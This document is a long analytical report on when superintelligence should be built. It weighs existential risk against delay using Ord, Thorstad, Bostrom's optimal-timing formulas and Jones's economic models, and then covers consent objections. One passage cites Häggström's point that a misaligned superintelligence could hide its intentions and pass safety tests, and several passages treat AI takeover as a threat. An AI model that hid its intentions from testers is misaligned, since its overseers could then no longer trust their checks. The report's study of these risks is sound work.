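The affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies. In *The precipice* (Ord, 2020), Ord estimates that about one part in five billion of it slips away each year, which comes to about four galaxies. He recognises that losing whole galaxies might seem to call for a desperate rush, but argues that the share lost is what counts, and that share is tiny. If the value of the future is proportional to the number of galaxies people can reach, one percentage point of existential risk is worth

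0.01 × 5 billion = 50 million years

of delay. This figure doesn't depend on how long the future lasts, so it sets an upper limit. For a future of a trillion years, the formula d = x × T would by itself justify waiting ten billion years, by which time most of the reachable galaxies would be gone. But a limit of 50 million years makes no practical difference to anyone choosing between this decade and the next.

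The EA Forum's entry gives a rougher estimate by Paul Christiano. The universe has lasted for about ten billion years, so its natural processes probably destroy no more than one part in ten billion of its potential each year, or a billionth over a decade. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade means an expected loss of a thousandth, a million times as much.

A civilisation that wants all its parts to stay in contact would lose even less by waiting. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) explains that the expansion of the universe will eventually isolate each group of galaxies held together by gravity, and that in 100 billion years our own group will be entirely separate from the rest of the Virgo Supercluster. Such a civilisation would gain little by settling beyond the largest group it can reach, so it has little reason to rush to more distant galaxies before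 they disappear.

### If the danger never ends

The weakest assumption in the derivation is the billion years. Suppose instead that humanity faces an extinction risk of 0.1% every year, and that nothing ever lowers it for good. Humanity can then expect to last about 1 ÷ 0.001 = 1,000 years, and one percentage point is worth

0.01 × 1,000 = 10 years

of delay, a million times less than before. The same formula gives the exchange rate for other futures:

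| Expected length of the future | Delay worth one percentage point of risk | Added risk that cancels the gain from one day |
|---|---|---|
| 500 years (20% risk per century) | 5 years | 1 in 180,000 |
| 1,000 years (0.1% risk per year) | 10 years | 1 in 365,000 |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years | 1 in 365 million |
| 1 billion years | 10 million years | 1 in 365 billion |

In the first two rows, speed has to be weighed against safety, and someone who could lower the risk by one percentage point by waiting twenty years should not wait. Even so, in the first row, bringing the Singularity forward by a year does more harm than good if it adds more than 0.2 percentage points of risk.

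Caring less about the future has the same effect as expecting it to be short. If we count each year for 1% less than the year before, the whole future counts for about as much as 100 undiscounted years, and reducing existential risk by one percentage point justifies only one year of delay. Ord rejects such discounting, as most moral philosophers do. He also cites evidence that people are roughly indifferent to when benefits arrive if they go to others, such as their children or future generations.

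Bostrom's figure of ten million years therefore requires the danger to be at least one percentage point now, or there would not be a percentage point to remove. It also requires the danger to fall later to around one in a billion per year, or humanity would not last a billion years.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall like this. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, accepts the total view and the expected-value rule, and asks how much it is then worth to reduce existential risk. In his simplest model, which he takes from Ord, every century has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. The future has an expected value of

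v × (1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth almost a thousand.

Now suppose that someone lowers this century's risk by a fraction f, for instance by a tenth, without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If humanity survives, it can expect v/r from this century and all later ones together, so the gain is

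f × r × v/r = f × v

The level of risk cancels out because a more dangerous world has more risk to remove but less of a future to save. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century of human life, which is a great deal but not astronomical.

The result is worse for pessimists if we measure reductions in risk in percentage points instead of fractions, because a percentage point is worth less when the overall risk is higher. People who call for more work on safety often stress how dangerous the present is, as Ord does when he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Unless the danger later passes, such estimates weaken the case that safety work has astronomical value.

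Thorstad then lets the value of each century grow. The next table gives the worth of reducing this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like the present one:

| Growth in value | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

Growth makes safety much more valuable, especially when the annual risk is low. But if that risk stays constant, growth makes speed more valuable in the same proportion, because a delay postpones all the growth. At a risk of 0.1% per year, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is still worth about ten years of delay.

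*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) challenges published estimates, including one from a 2013 paper by Bostrom. Bostrom supposed that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Thorstad objects that humanity faces this risk every century and would have to survive ten million centuries in a row. Even a one-in-100-million chance of doing so requires a risk of about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than 20%. People alive today can't achieve that alone, because every later generation would have to keep the risk down too.

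The second mistake is to ignore other dangers. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie studied a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. In one of their models, the programme costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad adds a total risk of 20% per century from all causes, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme lowers the risk only in the present century, it costs $35,000 to $100,000, compared with around $100 for the best global health charities. The same reasoning applies to AI, because making a superintelligence safe saves far fewer lives if something else soon kills everyone.

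Third, estimates of future lives often assume that people will fill all the space they have, but birth rates suggest otherwise. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if women average 1.66 children in the long run, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Most of them would live fairly soon, so a delay of a century would lose a large share of the total. How fast people settle space also matters. Christian Tarsney compared spending on survival with spending on global health, assuming that people settle the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. Spending on survival was better as long as the later extinction risk stayed below about 1.3% per century. If settlers instead take a thousand years to fill a planet before moving on, as Thorstad supposes, the threshold falls to about 0.15%.

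The objection about birth rates is weaker against people who expect a Singularity, because a superintelligence could change how people live and reproduce. Thorstad himself notes that digital minds designed to value expansion might come much closer than humans to filling the available space. The objection about lasting risk is harder to answer.

### The time of perils

The main reply is that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation passes through a "time of perils" when it first gains the power to destroy itself, and that those that learn to control this power are safe afterwards. Thorstad agrees that this could make safety astronomically valuable, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk very low. With a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth the following number of present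 centuries:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad explains why the length matters so much by comparing two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving, so a little extra protection may let them live a long life. The second will almost certainly die whatever anyone does, and might as well enjoy the time left.

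*High risk, low reward* considers three reasons the risk might fall. One is Ord's hope that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by becoming more patient and more united. Thorstad replies that several countries already have at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting with everyone else would make each of them care at most twenty times as much about humanity's survival. That would help, but the risk has to fall by a much larger factor.

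Leopold Aschenbrenner answers with an economic model in which people spend more on safety as they get richer, because another dollar of consumption means less to them and survival means more. In the model, this spending can drive existential risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but points out that the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, but in practice each country would rather leave the expense to others.

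The last answer is that people will spread to other planets, where no single disaster can reach them all. This works well against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in 10,000 per century. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a machine able to take over the Earth. Settlements many light-years apart might be safer, but they are thousands of years away.

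Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, concludes that the arguments that the dangerous period will end are too weak unless they appeal to AI. A superintelligence might end that period by managing the remaining risks itself. Thorstad doubts that a Singularity is likely but leaves this possibility open. People who expect a Singularity can reply that if a well-designed superintelligence would make humanity safe for good, then humanity faces the danger of creating it only once, and reducing that danger protects a very long future.

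But if superintelligence would end the other dangers, waiting for it also prolongs humanity's exposure to them. At 0.1% per year, a ten-year wait adds about one percentage point of risk, so it is worthwhile only if it makes the Singularity at least that much safer. For a one-point gain in safety, the longest worthwhile wait is again ten years, even if the future lasts a billion. Bostrom's figure of ten million years counts only the lost time and assumes that humanity survives the wait.

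### When the end comes forward too

The derivation also depends on humanity ending at a fixed date, so that a late start means fewer good years. If humanity's own progress causes the end instead, delay is better because it adds time at the present level without taking any away later. Ord compares hurrying in such a case to skipping an early song on an album that keeps getting better, since the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song overall.

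Faster progress wouldn't change when an asteroid hits, but it might bring forward a nuclear war, a shortage of resources, or the slow decay of institutions. Historians can show that progress has made lives longer and richer, but this doesn't tell us whether it also brings humanity's end closer. Ord thinks economists have missed this problem partly because their models often run forever. Each generation in such a model can borrow benefits from the next without the debt ever coming due, which reminds him of a Ponzi scheme.

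Ord is open to the argument that progress protects people from natural disasters, but says that there is little natural extinction risk to remove and that technology seems to have added larger risks. He sees more promise in cases where progress lets humanity skip some danger altogether. If advancing by a year means one less year of exposure to nuclear war, it could be worthwhile even though later dangers also come a year sooner.

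The Singularity might also make all later progress permanently faster. Ord calculates that the value of a lasting speed-up, unlike that of a one-off advance, grows with the length of the future, provided the end date is fixed and humanity's last years are better than its average ones. This would bring the value of speed closer to that of safety. But if the Singularity is coming anyway, hastening it only makes the speed-up start earlier.

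There is a stronger case for making the future better. In Ord's framework, a change that makes every future year 1% better is worth as much as multiplying humanity's chance of survival by 1.01. Improving the values that guide humanity before they become fixed could have this effect, but only if the improvement wouldn't have happened otherwise, which is hard to ensure. Choosing a superintelligence's initial goals is such an opportunity if it will keep whatever goals it starts with. For a total utilitarian with a long future in view, slightly improving those goals could be worth far more than building the superintelligence slightly sooner.

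### Which projects make the world safer

A total utilitarian who expects a long future should therefore judge any attempt to hasten the Singularity mainly by its effect on existential risk. Hurrying does more harm than good if it raises that risk even slightly. If it lowers the risk, that is the best reason to hurry, and saving the lives that would be lost to delay adds little to the case.

The same test applies to projects meant to improve safety. Suppose a project has a 51% chance of lowering existential risk by one in a million and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average it lowers the risk by two in 100 million, which for a billion-year future is worth 20 years of delay. Nobody could detect an error of two percentage points in these chances, but it would reverse them, and the project would then do as much harm as 20 years of delay. It would be one of the worst things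 a person could do instead of one of the best.

This practical difficulty isn't limited to AI. Ord and others have warned against developing a system for deflecting asteroids, because people could also use it to steer asteroids towards the Earth, and might be more likely to do that than to deflect one. Thorstad argues more broadly that if several leading estimates left out three important factors, later ones have probably left out others, so we may not know even roughly how much a given project is worth. Bostrom argues that a total utilitarian should minimise existential risk, but one has to study a particular laboratory, law or year's delay to find out whether it would reduce that risk.

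## The case for speed from the interests of people alive now

On the total view, reducing existential risk by one percentage point can be worth a delay of millions of years, but people alive now would not survive such a delay. Bostrom considered their interests in the last part of his 2003 paper, where he asked what utilitarians should do if they take a person-affecting view, which counts only people who will exist regardless of what we do.

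Bostrom argued that the best priority for people alive now depends on whether any of them will see the benefits of very advanced technology. If none will, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people. That would be a huge disaster, but on a similar scale to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be one important cause among several. But he thought technological forecasts were too unreliable for anyone to put the chance of a Singularity or a cure for ageing within our lifetimes below 1%. The benefits might also be enormous. More money does little for people who already have enough, and Bill Gates does not seem vastly happier than people of modest means. But longer lives and greater mental powers may not lose their value in the same way.

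Someone who reasons this way has to weigh the risk of dying of old age before the benefits arrive against the risk of dying in a catastrophe on the way. Bostrom did not calculate this balance in 2003, but he did in 2026.

### Risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because refusing to play roulette keeps a person safe, while people who never build superintelligence still die. He replies to the title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the danger, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. He puts the present toll at 170,000 deaths a day.

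Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live for several more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. The operation could kill them at once, but if it succeeds they gain many healthy years. Whether and when to operate depends on how the patient feels about risk, how much they value later years, how much better life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available. Bostrom turns each of these into a variable. He counts only people alive now, whereas earlier models of the same trade-off, such as Binder's and Aschenbrenner's, mostly take the standpoint of humanity as a whole.

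### Forty years against 1,400

The simplest model offers two choices: launch a superintelligence today or never launch one. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 years and half the world's people are younger than their early thirties. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that constant rate a person lives for 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years, on average. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

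(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97.1%

If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the limit rises to 98.6%. But the limit depends heavily on how much medicine can extend life. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 left instead of 40, and life is no better than it is now, the limit is 33.3%.

Bostrom has warned against reading the result as a claim that a 97% risk is acceptable. He means only that, on these assumptions, launching increases life expectancy up to that level of risk. The misreading is understandable, because the paper's own table of these limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". The model leaves out how people feel about risking their lives and how the gains and losses fall on different groups. A larger omission is the option of launching later, rather than today or never.

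### How long to wait

Suppose that safety work lowers the risk by a steady fraction each year. People can then wait for a safer launch, but some of them will die in the meantime. Bostrom finds that the wait that gives people alive now the longest life expectancy is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

- t* is the best waiting time in years.
- p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
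- r is the rate at which that chance falls. If it falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g).
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 0.025.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or 0.000714.
- ln is the natural logarithm. If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

The formula comes from comparing a launch now with a launch slightly later. If the risk is currently p, another year of safety work raises the chance of surviving the launch by about r × p. The year of ordinary life that people get while they wait is worth m₁, since it is one year compared with 1,400. On the other side, a fraction m₀ of people die during the year, and each of them loses a 1 − p chance of a very long life. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the two sides are equal:

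r × p + m₁ = m₀ × (1 − p), so p = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

This is the risk at which to launch, and t* is simply the time it takes to get down to it.

If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is 0.105 and the launch point is 0.0243 ÷ 0.1304, or about 19%. Reaching that point takes 9.4 years from a starting risk of 50% and about eight months from 20%. In both cases people launch with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, because by then another year of waiting would lower their chance of reaching the long life by about two percentage points through deaths and raise it by about two through added safety. When the risk starts at 50%, waiting until the launch point raises a person's chance of reaching the long life from 50% to 64%, even after allowing for the chance that they die first.

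*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting times for many other combinations, including these:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | never |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
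| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

A short wait makes sense when safety improves very quickly, because the work is soon done, and also when it hardly improves, because waiting gains little. Long waits make sense only when the risk is very high and safety progress is fairly slow.

The level of risk at which people should launch varies just as much. In this model, they should launch once the risk is below 3.4% if it falls by half each year, or below 69% if it falls by 1% a year. A high tolerable risk therefore mostly reflects slow progress on safety. Bostrom chose these rates to cover the whole range of possibilities, and nobody has measured the real one.

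Raising the figure of 1,400 years would change the results little. Even if people who survived the launch never died, the launch point in the 10% case would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%, and the wait from a 50% risk would shorten from 9.4 years to 9.1. A smaller medical benefit makes more difference. If people had 60 years left after the launch, the launch point would drop to 6.4% and the wait would be over 19 years.

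Near the launch point, reducing risk by one percentage point justifies about six months of delay for people alive now, compared with ten million years on the total view if the future lasts a billion years.

The death rate in the model is too high for short delays, though. Bostrom gets 2.5% a year by assuming that people with an average of 40 years left die at a constant rate, but most people alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. With 0.8% in place of 2.5%, the launch point in the 10% case falls to about 6%. The wait becomes about 19 years for an initial risk of 50%, and 11 years instead of eight months for an initial risk of 20%. The best waits would be somewhat shorter than this, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Even so, the case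 for a quick launch is clearly weaker than in the published table.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three complications, one on top of another. These are the best waits when the risk falls by 10% a year:

| Model | 20% risk today | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
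| Life after launch is also twice as good | launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People are also averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting makes people more cautious because most of the benefit lies centuries away, while a failed launch would kill them soon. Its effect is greatest where safety work is slow. If the risk is 50% and safety work makes no progress, discounting changes the best choice from launching now to never launching. If the risk falls by only 0.1% a year, the best choice is to wait 142 years. By then about 97% of the people in the model would have died, so waiting that long is close to never launching.

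A better life after the launch makes people less willing to wait, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, people who discount the future at 3% a year should still wait until the risk is below about 34% if it is falling by 10% a year, because they care about whether they reach the good life at all. If the difference in quality is large enough, discounting also favors launching sooner instead of later, because impatient people don't want to put off the better life.

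The last complication is that most people would refuse a coin flip that would either double their remaining life or end it now. Bostrom estimates this caution from studies of how people value extra years of life. In his typical case, a person would refuse the coin flip but accept the same bet with a 60% chance of winning. Such mild caution lengthens the waits by only a year or two. But the studies look at choices about ordinary medical treatment, which may not show how people would feel about a bet on everyone's life.

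### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The models so far assume that people could launch a superintelligence today, but people would first have to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. Bostrom therefore splits the time before the launch into a first phase, in which people develop AGI, and a second, in which they have it but hold back from using it widely.

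He expects safety work to go faster at the start of the second phase, because researchers could study the actual system instead of extrapolating from its predecessors, and could use its abilities to help them. After some weeks or months they would have solved the easier problems, and progress would slow to its earlier pace and eventually become very slow. Waiting makes sense while the risk is falling fast, even if the risk is already small. Once progress slows, the harm from waiting outweighs the benefit. The best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years.

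If people can also choose the length of the first phase, shortening it is often best. In one of Bostrom's examples, AGI would normally take five years, but the best launch date is 1.3 years away. Hurrying gets researchers sooner to the period when their work is most useful, and fewer people die before the launch. This is his argument for hastening rather than merely not delaying, and it depends on a burst of progress once AGI exists. Bostrom gives plausible reasons to expect this burst but no measurements. If it is weak, or if competitors make a pause impossible, hurrying through the first phase only makes the danger arrive sooner.

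Death rates could also change as AGI approaches. New weapons or a major war would make a long pause more dangerous. Better medicine would make it less dangerous, but Bostrom doubts that medicine could lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people.

A fixed pause also makes no use of what people learn during it. In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and it fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk. If they ran a test at the start, a pass would lower their estimate of the risk from 50% to about 20%, and a fail would raise it to about 80%. The best plan is to launch soon after good results and keep working after bad ones. Unless the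 system starts out very dangerous, this usually means launching within a year or two.

The weakness here is the assumption that dangerous systems tend to fail the tests. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström points out, in a different context, that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its intentions. Such a system would pass the tests, and people would launch it sooner as a result.

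In Bostrom's account, the people who gain from speed include the old and sick, who can't wait long, and those with hard lives, who have less to lose and more to gain. Many ethicists and economists give extra weight to the worst off, and doing so here shortens the optimal delay before the singularity. Bostrom reports that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

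Bostrom considers the view that a life is full at about seventy, so further years add little. This would favour a much longer wait, because the young would have the most to lose from a failed launch and the old would have little to gain from a successful one. He replies that people who think this are imagining old age with its usual illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. Even now, old people want to live, and in a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would not give up more than one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

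Bostrom sums this up as advice to move quickly towards AGI, then be ready to slow down just before using it on a large scale ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any policy, partly because trying to impose a pause could backfire in many ways.

### Riches or longer lives

In Bostrom's models the prize is mainly a longer life. Superintelligence might also make people very rich, and the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk that would justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which came out in a journal in 2024, supposes that AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. Society has to decide how many years to use it. Another year brings 10% more consumption, and it costs a 1% chance of losing everything. If v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption,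 the AI is worth using as long as

1% × v ≤ 10%, so v ≤ 10

Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000 per person, so their ratio, v, is now around 6. It rises as people grow richer, because further purchases matter less to them and staying alive matters more. How quickly it rises depends on γ (gamma), which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. When someone's consumption doubles, an additional dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

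| γ | Years of use | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times as high | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times as high | 2% |

If γ is 1, a one-in-three chance of extinction is worth taking for a 55-fold rise in living standards. If γ is 2 or 3, society should stop using the AI after a few years. The result also depends heavily on the yearly risk of extinction. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, the limit for v is 5, which Americans have already passed, so society should not use the AI at all for any of the three values of γ.

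Jones also considers a risk that people take only once, when they first switch the AI on. Growth then rises from 2% a year to 10%, or consumption becomes infinite at once, which is the economists' version of a singularity. The AI may also halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, so that people live for 200 years instead of 100. The highest extinction risk worth taking is:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
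|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is above 1, consumption can improve a life only up to a limit, and rich people are already fairly close to it, so even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk. Longer life has no such limit in the model, because a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction both reduce a person's chance of dying. Someone likely to die of cancer may accept a one-in-four risk from AI if AI would cure the cancer.

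*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, uses a different model in which the danger grows along with consumption. The results follow the same pattern. When the equivalent of γ is above 1, society should accept very little existential risk however much AI speeds up growth, and when it is 1 or below, society should accept much more. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), a summary for non-economists, Tom Houlden explains that Jones's answer depends mainly on the gains from AI, the threat from it, and how consumption affects wellbeing. People therefore have reason to disagree, since a poor person gains much more from extra consumption than a rich one and so has more reason to accept the risk.

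Jones and Bostrom get similar results when they assume similar medical benefits. Jones's limits of 25 to 30% for a doubled lifespan are close to Bostrom's 33% for 20 extra years. Bostrom's much higher limits come from his assumption that people would live 35 times as long. For anyone whose γ is 2 or more, the hope of much longer life could justify a large risk, but the hope of abundance could not.

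Jones also finds that caring more about the future can make people either more or less cautious. With γ at 2 and almost no discounting, the highest risk worth taking for infinite consumption falls from 7% to 3%, since more is at stake. But if AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 91%. He illustrates this with a world in which the same number of people are born each year and everyone lives twice as long after AI arrives. Twice as many people are alive at any time, so someone who adds up their wellbeing would accept a risk of up to 50%. Most of the gain goes to people not yet born, who could have it anyway if society waited for a safer AI. The limit applies only if people must take the risk now or give up longer lives for good, and Jones notes that it may be best to wait while safety work can still lower the risk.

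### Consent, children and the end of the world

Building a superintelligence puts everyone at risk, including people who would refuse, whereas a heart patient who chooses an operation risks only their own life. Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He grants that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. Yudkowsky and Soares add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying or their families whether they want to put those families in danger for the chance of a cure.

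A supporter of speed can answer that a ban is also imposed on people who never agreed to it, some of whom will die waiting for a cure. The dispute then depends on whether withholding a rescue is as bad as putting people in danger. Medicine usually treats endangering people as worse. A surgeon who operates on someone against their will wrongs them even if the odds were good, while one who declines a risky operation may only disappoint the patient.

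Häggström also doubts that Bostrom's arithmetic reflects what people want. He thinks the average person would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He offers no survey, but the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to act for people based on preferences they may not have. Häggström considers it paternalism to reply that people misjudge their own interests, and he does not want paternalism from someone prepared to risk everyone's death.

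People might refuse partly because they care about others. Bostrom allows for this, but thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. A grandmother may accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have time to wait, while the grandchildren may want an earlier one for her. This reasoning applies to relatives who are already alive, but not to children people hope to have or to the wish that humanity should carry on. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a LessWrong post, lists neglect of this wish among the paper's main weaknesses.

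Even a modest concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of 9.4 years, a launch at 19% risk and a life expectancy of about 910 years. Someone willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of later generations could wait almost 20 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%. Life expectancy changes so little around the best launch date that people can make humanity much safer by giving up a small part of their own.

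Bostrom answers that he is examining one part of ethics at a time. In a note at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that anyone who wants the best date overall must also consider factors he left out. He does not claim that only existing people matter. He also points out that his earlier papers took the opposite standpoint, and that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. That is true, but spending little on the distant future doesn't mean governments are indifferent to whether there is one.

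Häggström is not satisfied with this defence and accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that it should hurry if certain assumptions hold. The paper does state its assumptions in its subtitle and opening pages, but it ends with practical advice, which policymakers are more likely to remember than the assumptions.

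A further objection is that Bostrom's arithmetic counts a 97% chance that a launch kills everyone the same as the certain death of 97% of people. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. But the plan would leave survivors who could have descendants, and anyone who cares even slightly about that should think the gamble is worse. Jones treats the two alike in his own model but notes that many people do not, and that their view could justify lower limits on risk. Bostrom replies that deliberately killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even when the expected number of deaths is the same. He also notes that a plan that spares only a few would leave people with very unequal lives. These are good reasons to reject the plan, but they don't make the gamble any better.

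A failed launch might not kill everyone. Bostrom notes that some people might survive a misaligned superintelligence, in which case people could accept a higher chance of misalignment than his limits on extinction risk suggest. But the LessWrong post argues that some outcomes are worse than death, possibly including the permanent, total victory of one's political enemies. The models treat a failed launch as death and nothing worse, so if some failures would leave people alive in misery, the tolerable risk is lower than the formulas give.

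### Other ways to save the dying

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence built in a hurry to kill everyone, including the patients it was meant to save, so they do not think delay would sacrifice any lives. Bostrom's model largely supports waiting if their estimate of the danger is right. If the risk today is 99%, the best wait is about 16 years if the risk falls by 10% a year and over 35 years if it falls by 1% a year. They disagree with supporters of an early launch mainly about the size of the risk, not about how much the lives of the sick are worth.

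Yudkowsky and Soares propose three other ways to save people. Ordinary biomedical research can continue, including work on gene therapy and cancer vaccines. Narrow AI systems built for medicine can speed up this research without the danger of a general superintelligence. People who die before the cures arrive can have their brains preserved, in the hope that later doctors can revive them. They argue that any AI able to offer immortality could almost certainly restore a person from a well-preserved brain. They recommend preservation even to people who care only about their own survival, because they think it offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence would.

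Preservation would change Bostrom's calculation a great deal, because some people who died before the launch could be revived later. If half of them could be, the relevant death rate would fall from 2.5% to 1.25% a year. With a launch risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait would then lengthen from 9.4 years to about 15, and the risk at launch would be 10% instead of 19%.

Bostrom accepts that progress in brain preservation or in treating ageing would justify a later launch. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing methods already preserve brains well enough, but that the social obstacles are formidable, since hardly anyone has signed up in the decades these methods have been available. It would be easier to persuade people to use treatments for ageing, but progress on them has been slow. These are fair points about what will happen if nobody makes an effort,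 but this report asks where effort should go. A cause that few people have tried to advance may have more room for improvement than the already heavily funded AI industry.

Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for a safer launch of superintelligence, and fewer people would die during the wait than die in ten years at today's rate. He models many rates of progress in AI safety but doesn't estimate how likely such a medical breakthrough is. Without that estimate, his models can show that living people would gain from superintelligence, but not that hastening it would save more of them than working on ageing directly.

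## Later arguments for speed: abundance and machine successors

Bostrom assumes in his models that a superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, but he doesn't explain how medicine would achieve this. Dario Amodei, who worked as a biologist before he co-founded Anthropic, has tried to describe the steps. His essays are part of a revival of the case for speed that began around 2022, in which advocates promise people health and wealth. Some advocates of speed go further and argue that humanity's survival matters less than it seems, because the machines that replaced us could have good lives.

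### A century of medicine in ten years

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do at a computer, and can work on a task for weeks without supervision. Its owners can run millions of copies, each thinking ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what it could achieve in its first five to ten years. He rejects "the Singularity", by which he means the idea that such an AI would transform the world within days.

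His method comes from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots, and a project with plenty of intelligence may also be short of something else. Amodei lists what that could be:

- **Time:** cells grow and animals age at their own speed.
- **Data:** particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Predictability:** some systems are so chaotic that a far better mind could see only slightly further ahead.
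- **Permission:** laws, habits and governments stand in the way, sometimes for good reasons.
- **Physics:** nothing travels faster than light.

He expects that, given enough time, intelligence will make it possible to get around most of these limits, for instance by using cells in a dish to learn what scientists now learn from live animals.

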